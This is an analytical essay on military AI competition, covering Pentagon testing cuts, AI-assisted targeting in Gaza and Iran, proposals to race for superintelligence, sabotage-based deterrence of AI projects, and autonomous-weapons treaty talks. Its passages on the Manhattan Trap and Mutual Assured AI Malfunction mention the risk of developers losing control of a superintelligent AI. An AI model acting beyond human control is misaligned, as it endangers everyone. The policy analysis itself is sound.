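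AI has spread slowly through the American military. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses autonomous drones as a case study and draws on interviews with American and Ukrainian personnel and on Steckler's own time as an army aviator. Most military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people process data, and drones still need a good deal of piloting. Steckler blames the slow spread on entrenched habits, slow budgeting and purchasing, and a weakened industrial base. Mass-producing drones would also require non-Chinese parts that do not yet exist.

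Steckler thinks these barriers will be hard to remove quickly unless national survival is threatened. That counts against the idea that rivalry with China is already making the Pentagon rush into automation. Steckler expects that a total war would remove many of the barriers, but perhaps too late to help.

The Replicator programme shows how haste and delay can go together. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to counter China by fielding thousands of cheap drones. According to the Defense One commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, the Pentagon rushed to buy ready-made models and found that many were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Others had technical faults, cost too much or did not work with existing command systems. The Pentagon dissolved the programme in late 2025 and gave its work to the Autonomous Warfare Group.

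### What has happened to testing

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after significant changes. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, and some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences that protect a ship or base from missiles.

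The directive was still the Pentagon's basic policy on AI weapons when Defense One's commentary appeared in 2026. The commentary describes growing anxiety in Congress that the policy cannot work for swarms, because no one can supervise thousands of drones at once. This overstates the conflict, because the directive leaves room for an officer to exercise judgement over a swarm by limiting where, when and against what it may attack. But the wider those limits, the more safety depends on testing, and the Pentagon has been weakening its test system.

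In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46. Congress had created the office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth said that some of its work was redundant and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole department. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracts and hiring unless they are set by law, and the strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release.

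President Trump reinforced the policy in June with a memorandum that called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars was assurance, which means making sure that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. According to Kane and Chaudhry, however, the memorandum assigned no office or money to this work.

The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the limits the company wanted to keep on their military use. On 1 May 2026 the department raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced AI for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate their products.

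Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers to speed were overdue for removal, but they mainly argue that limiting testing to a month defeats its own purpose. Operators who do not know how a model fails may trust it too much, especially when it produces fluent recommendations with exact coordinates, or they may distrust it and stop using it. Commercial models also change constantly, so the Pentagon cannot test one once and rely on the result for years, as it might with a missile. Nor had the Pentagon achieved the promised results by moving faster, since it missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

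Steckler agrees that the Pentagon should modernise testing rather than gut it. The changes since 2025 are good evidence that the Pentagon has lowered its safeguards, but they do not show that a weapon has failed as a result. The effects may take years to appear.

### What is causing the haste

The official reason for adopting military AI quickly is rivalry. The White House's 2025 AI plan called on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI to keep America's global military lead. But armed forces have also cut tests without pressure from rivals. The V-22 Osprey's developers skipped most of one set of tests to meet a funding deadline. Four crashes during the aircraft's development killed 30 service members. Scharre also cites the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years to get from an idea to its first operational deployment, as evidence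 that slow bureaucracies can skip tests too.

The 30-day rule is more directly linked to the technology industry. The 30 days start when an American company releases a model, regardless of what China has fielded. If Chinese progress stopped tomorrow, companies would still release new models and the Pentagon would still want them. Rivalry helps explain why officials accept the risk, but the timetable follows commercial release dates. The cut to the test office was also partly meant to save money.

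The Chinese military publishes too little about its testing to show whether it tests less rigorously than the United States, as the American commission of 2021 predicted, or whether it has shortened its tests in response to American policy. There is therefore public evidence that the United States, which fears falling behind, has lowered its own safeguards, but not that China has done the same in response, as a race to the bottom would require.

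### How armies have used AI in war

In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute catalogued 381 systems with some autonomy and found that many used it for tasks such as navigation. The autonomous weapons among them were mostly defensive, such as guns and missiles that protect ships and bases from incoming fire. The main exception was the loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for radar signals.

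The war in Ukraine has since given armies a practical reason to automate attacks. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, often in the last few hundred metres before impact. One response is software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Once the link is lost, however, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

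This looks much like the pressure that Robert Work described, in which a force gives machines more control because its enemy leaves it little choice. But the two armies also began to fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, so it does not replace autonomy everywhere. Still, its use shows that competition does not always push armies towards less human control, even in a desperate war.

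In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is right, human approval had become little more than a formality because the military wanted to strike many targets quickly. Fear of an opponent's faster AI cannot explain this, since Hamas had no comparable system.

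The United States also sought speed, on a larger scale, in its 2026 campaign against Iran. US Central Command used Claude, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry put this at more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate indicates how many reviewers are needed to check the targets carefully, but not how long anyone spent on each one, because many teams can work at once. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights.

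None of these three wars is a good test of the security dilemma, which concerns states that arm out of fear before any fighting starts. Ukraine comes closest because each side adapts to the other's machines, but the two were already at war. In Gaza and Iran, the stronger side used AI against an enemy that had much less of it. These cases support the worry about weak human control, but they suggest that something other than a race between equals causes it.

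However, wartime lessons do affect what militaries buy in peacetime. Benjamin Jensen, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Task & Purpose that $100,000 Iranian drones had destroyed radars worth millions. In October 2026 Hegseth said that the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions in later years. Chinese planners have to prepare for those drones whether the Pentagon got the idea from Ukraine, Iran or fear of China.

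## Attempts to win, deter or limit the race

Governments can respond to the rivalry by trying to win it, by threatening anyone who comes close to winning, or by agreeing to limits. Plans to win or to threaten mostly concern superintelligence. Diplomats negotiating limits have spent more time on autonomous weapons, which armies are already buying.

### Winning

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project to win the race to artificial general intelligence. The US Army ran the original project in secret, but this one would work through private companies. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for their supplies, so that suppliers would fill their orders before those of other customers.

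Several heads of AI companies argue that democracies must stay ahead of China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, keep advanced chips from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted its terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same year that the world had to choose between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The argument needs close examination because all three men run companies that could profit from such policies, though their financial interest does not refute it.

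The best argument for a lead is that it could make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, while a country only a couple of months ahead could not. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, because the level of safety a leader can maintain equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. But the same formula shows that a crash programme could reduce safety if it also increased enmity. For example, if it raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 60 percent.

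In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the plan are also reasons to reject it. A crash programme makes most sense if superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, but rivals who believe this have a reason to attack before the programme succeeds. An AI able to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and a race gives them less time to prevent that. Even a successful programme could concentrate so much power in a few hands that democracy at home might not survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint to a race, as in a Stag Hunt.

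Supporters of the programme can reply that China may race anyway, so American restraint would only change who wins. This reply is strong if China is already racing towards superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign of such a race. They also note that at most one state can win, and it might not be the United States.

The risk of attack depends on what the rival believes. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, and a government that dismisses it will not start a war over it. A publicly announced Manhattan Project would make war more likely because Beijing would see that Washington took superintelligence seriously. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence does not depend on Beijing's beliefs, so it is harder to escape.

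### Deterring a bid for dominance

The threat of attack might deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other.

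In their account, a state has reason to fear that a rival building superintelligence might control it and dominate the world, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either way, the state would want to sabotage the project. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks on the data centres' power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. States that expect sabotage should not think such a project worth attempting.

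Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this stand-off already exists. They propose that states make it more stable by spelling out what would provoke sabotage, building data centres far from cities and opening their projects to some inspection.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can detect a bid for AI dominance in time. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and spies can penetrate companies. But the same data centre can serve ordinary customers, and the decisive advance might be an improvement in software. A missile launch is a single event, but AI improves in many steps, so a state might never find an obvious moment to act. Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), raised such problems soon after the proposal appeared.

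Sabotage would also have to work. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, was a computer worm widely thought to be American and Israeli work. It wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. An AI developer could likewise recover from sabotage, by keeping copies of its models elsewhere and starting again from them. If a rival had a 70 percent chance of noticing a bid in time and then a 70 percent chance of stopping it, the bid would still succeed about half of the time.

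Nuclear deterrence can work despite such odds because few governments would accept even a small chance of losing their cities. A state whose bid for superintelligence failed might lose only time and some expensive computers, so it might think the attempt worthwhile. Sabotage could still be useful if states used the delay to negotiate, but it would not replace an agreement.

Preparing for sabotage creates the same dilemma as computer espionage, because a state that finds a rival in its networks cannot tell whether the rival wants to deter a bid for dominance or to make its own bid safely. The rival also cannot prove that its threat is real without helping the state fix the weakness that the sabotage would exploit.

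Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. A threat to escalate would therefore be least believable early on, when small acts of sabotage would be safest, and would become more believable as confrontation grew more dangerous.

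### Talks on autonomous weapons

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet adopted as a regular weapon. Campaigners hoped for a similar early ban on autonomous weapons.

Members held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. A conference in 2021 failed to start negotiations on a treaty. In 2023 members told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open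 whether the rules would be legally binding.

The group finished its draft in September 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the final report for understating the group's progress but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them in November. However, a single country can block a decision because the Convention works by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

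On the first day of the November conference, Russia objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers such as the European Union, so delegates met informally. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

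At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, delegates announced a compromise. They will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of experts will report in 2028, but the decision does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reprints a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the compromise a significant step forward. Most supporters of a treaty had wanted more. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, had shown broad support for binding rules midway through the week.

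The United States and Russia have long resisted new limits on military AI, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. American diplomats have added that more precise weapons could spare civilians. This resistance fits the security dilemma, since neither state wants limits that the other might evade. But both would also resist if they simply wanted the weapons, so it is impossible to tell from the talks which motive matters more.

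Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A ban that the strongest military powers did not join might create a norm against autonomous weapons, but it would not reassure those powers' neighbours.

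Delegates also disagree about what the rules should cover. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the September text as a definition, but Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who used to work at the Pentagon, say negotiators have agreed only on how to characterise the weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they argue that autonomy is a matter of degree. Some people picture a cruise missile that can operate without satellite navigation, and others a machine that decides for itself whom to kill.

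A broad definition of autonomous weapons could cover the American Patriot missile system and ships' defensive guns, which since the 1980s have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person, while a narrow one might cover almost nothing. In 2018 China listed the traits that made such weapons unacceptable to it, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn to exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so China could support a ban on it without giving up much. Horowitz and Kahn think lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous.

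### Declarations and confidence-building measures

Governments have also made non-binding commitments. A series of summits on responsible military AI produced three of the four main texts, and the United States wrote the fourth.

| Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
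| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of them. In A Coruña, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

The American declaration calls for rigorous testing, senior oversight of high-risk uses and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These measures directly address the race to the bottom, but no one checks compliance, so a government can endorse the declaration and still cut testing. The Pentagon halved the staff of its independent test office in 2025, two years after Washington published the declaration.

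When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, so it would permit AI in the warning and advisory systems that could mislead the person making it. The two presidents set up no means of checking each other's compliance. In December 2024, Congress put a similar principle into the annual US defence law as a statement of policy.

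Their promise has wide support in principle. In June 2026 Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, the people and systems through which leaders order or withhold nuclear strikes. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Geiss also said the superpowers were not talking enough about nuclear weapons and that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He suggested a moratorium on crossing dangerous technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped Washington and Beijing would discuss it.

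Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice, are a more modest option. They lower the risk of misreading a rival but don't limit its weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest that such measures may suit the present better than arms control, because governments are still working out how they want to use AI.

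In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft in 2021. Such an agreement could have helped in RAND's wargame, where China may have thought that shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that can see each other's capabilities cut safety. The agreement would avoid this problem because navies could explain how their machines will behave without revealing everything the machines can do.

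### What inspectors can check

Nuclear arms control worked best with things people could count. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It expired in February 2026.

Counting missiles was not always enough to verify compliance with a treaty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz describe the two as identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Experts on both sides could check such measurements against an objective standard.

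There is no equivalent for AI yet. An inspector who examined a drone could not easily tell whether its software would wait for a person's approval. Researchers are developing methods to explain what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who point out that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change during long negotiations.

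Inspectors would find it easier to check the hardware used in a race to superintelligence. Developers train the most advanced models on enormous numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and sit in large data centres. States could count these chips and monitor their use, although an advance in software might let a developer do more with fewer. The same approach would do little to limit autonomous weapons, because a drone's software can run on a small, cheap chip.

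### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. They think China wants limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification argument. They recommend that the United States move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and skilled people.

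They support their warning about cheating with the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German arms after the First World War, and with Soviet and Russian violations of later treaties. But by their own account, other countries knew that Germany was violating Versailles and lacked the will to respond. That is a reason to agree in advance on the consequences of cheating. A state can also leave a treaty when its rival cheats. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the missile treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew.

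China's lag behind the United States is a weak reason to reject limits, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries really stopped. The objection therefore depends on whether China could cheat secretly, which is more plausible for software than for a large data centre.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has a similar problem, because denying China chips requires knowing where the chips go. They describe a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States and its allies could track chips well enough to enforce a blockade, inspectors could use much of the same information to enforce a limit. If they could not, some chips would evade both policies, and the blockade would also give Beijing another reason to believe that Washington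 wants supremacy.
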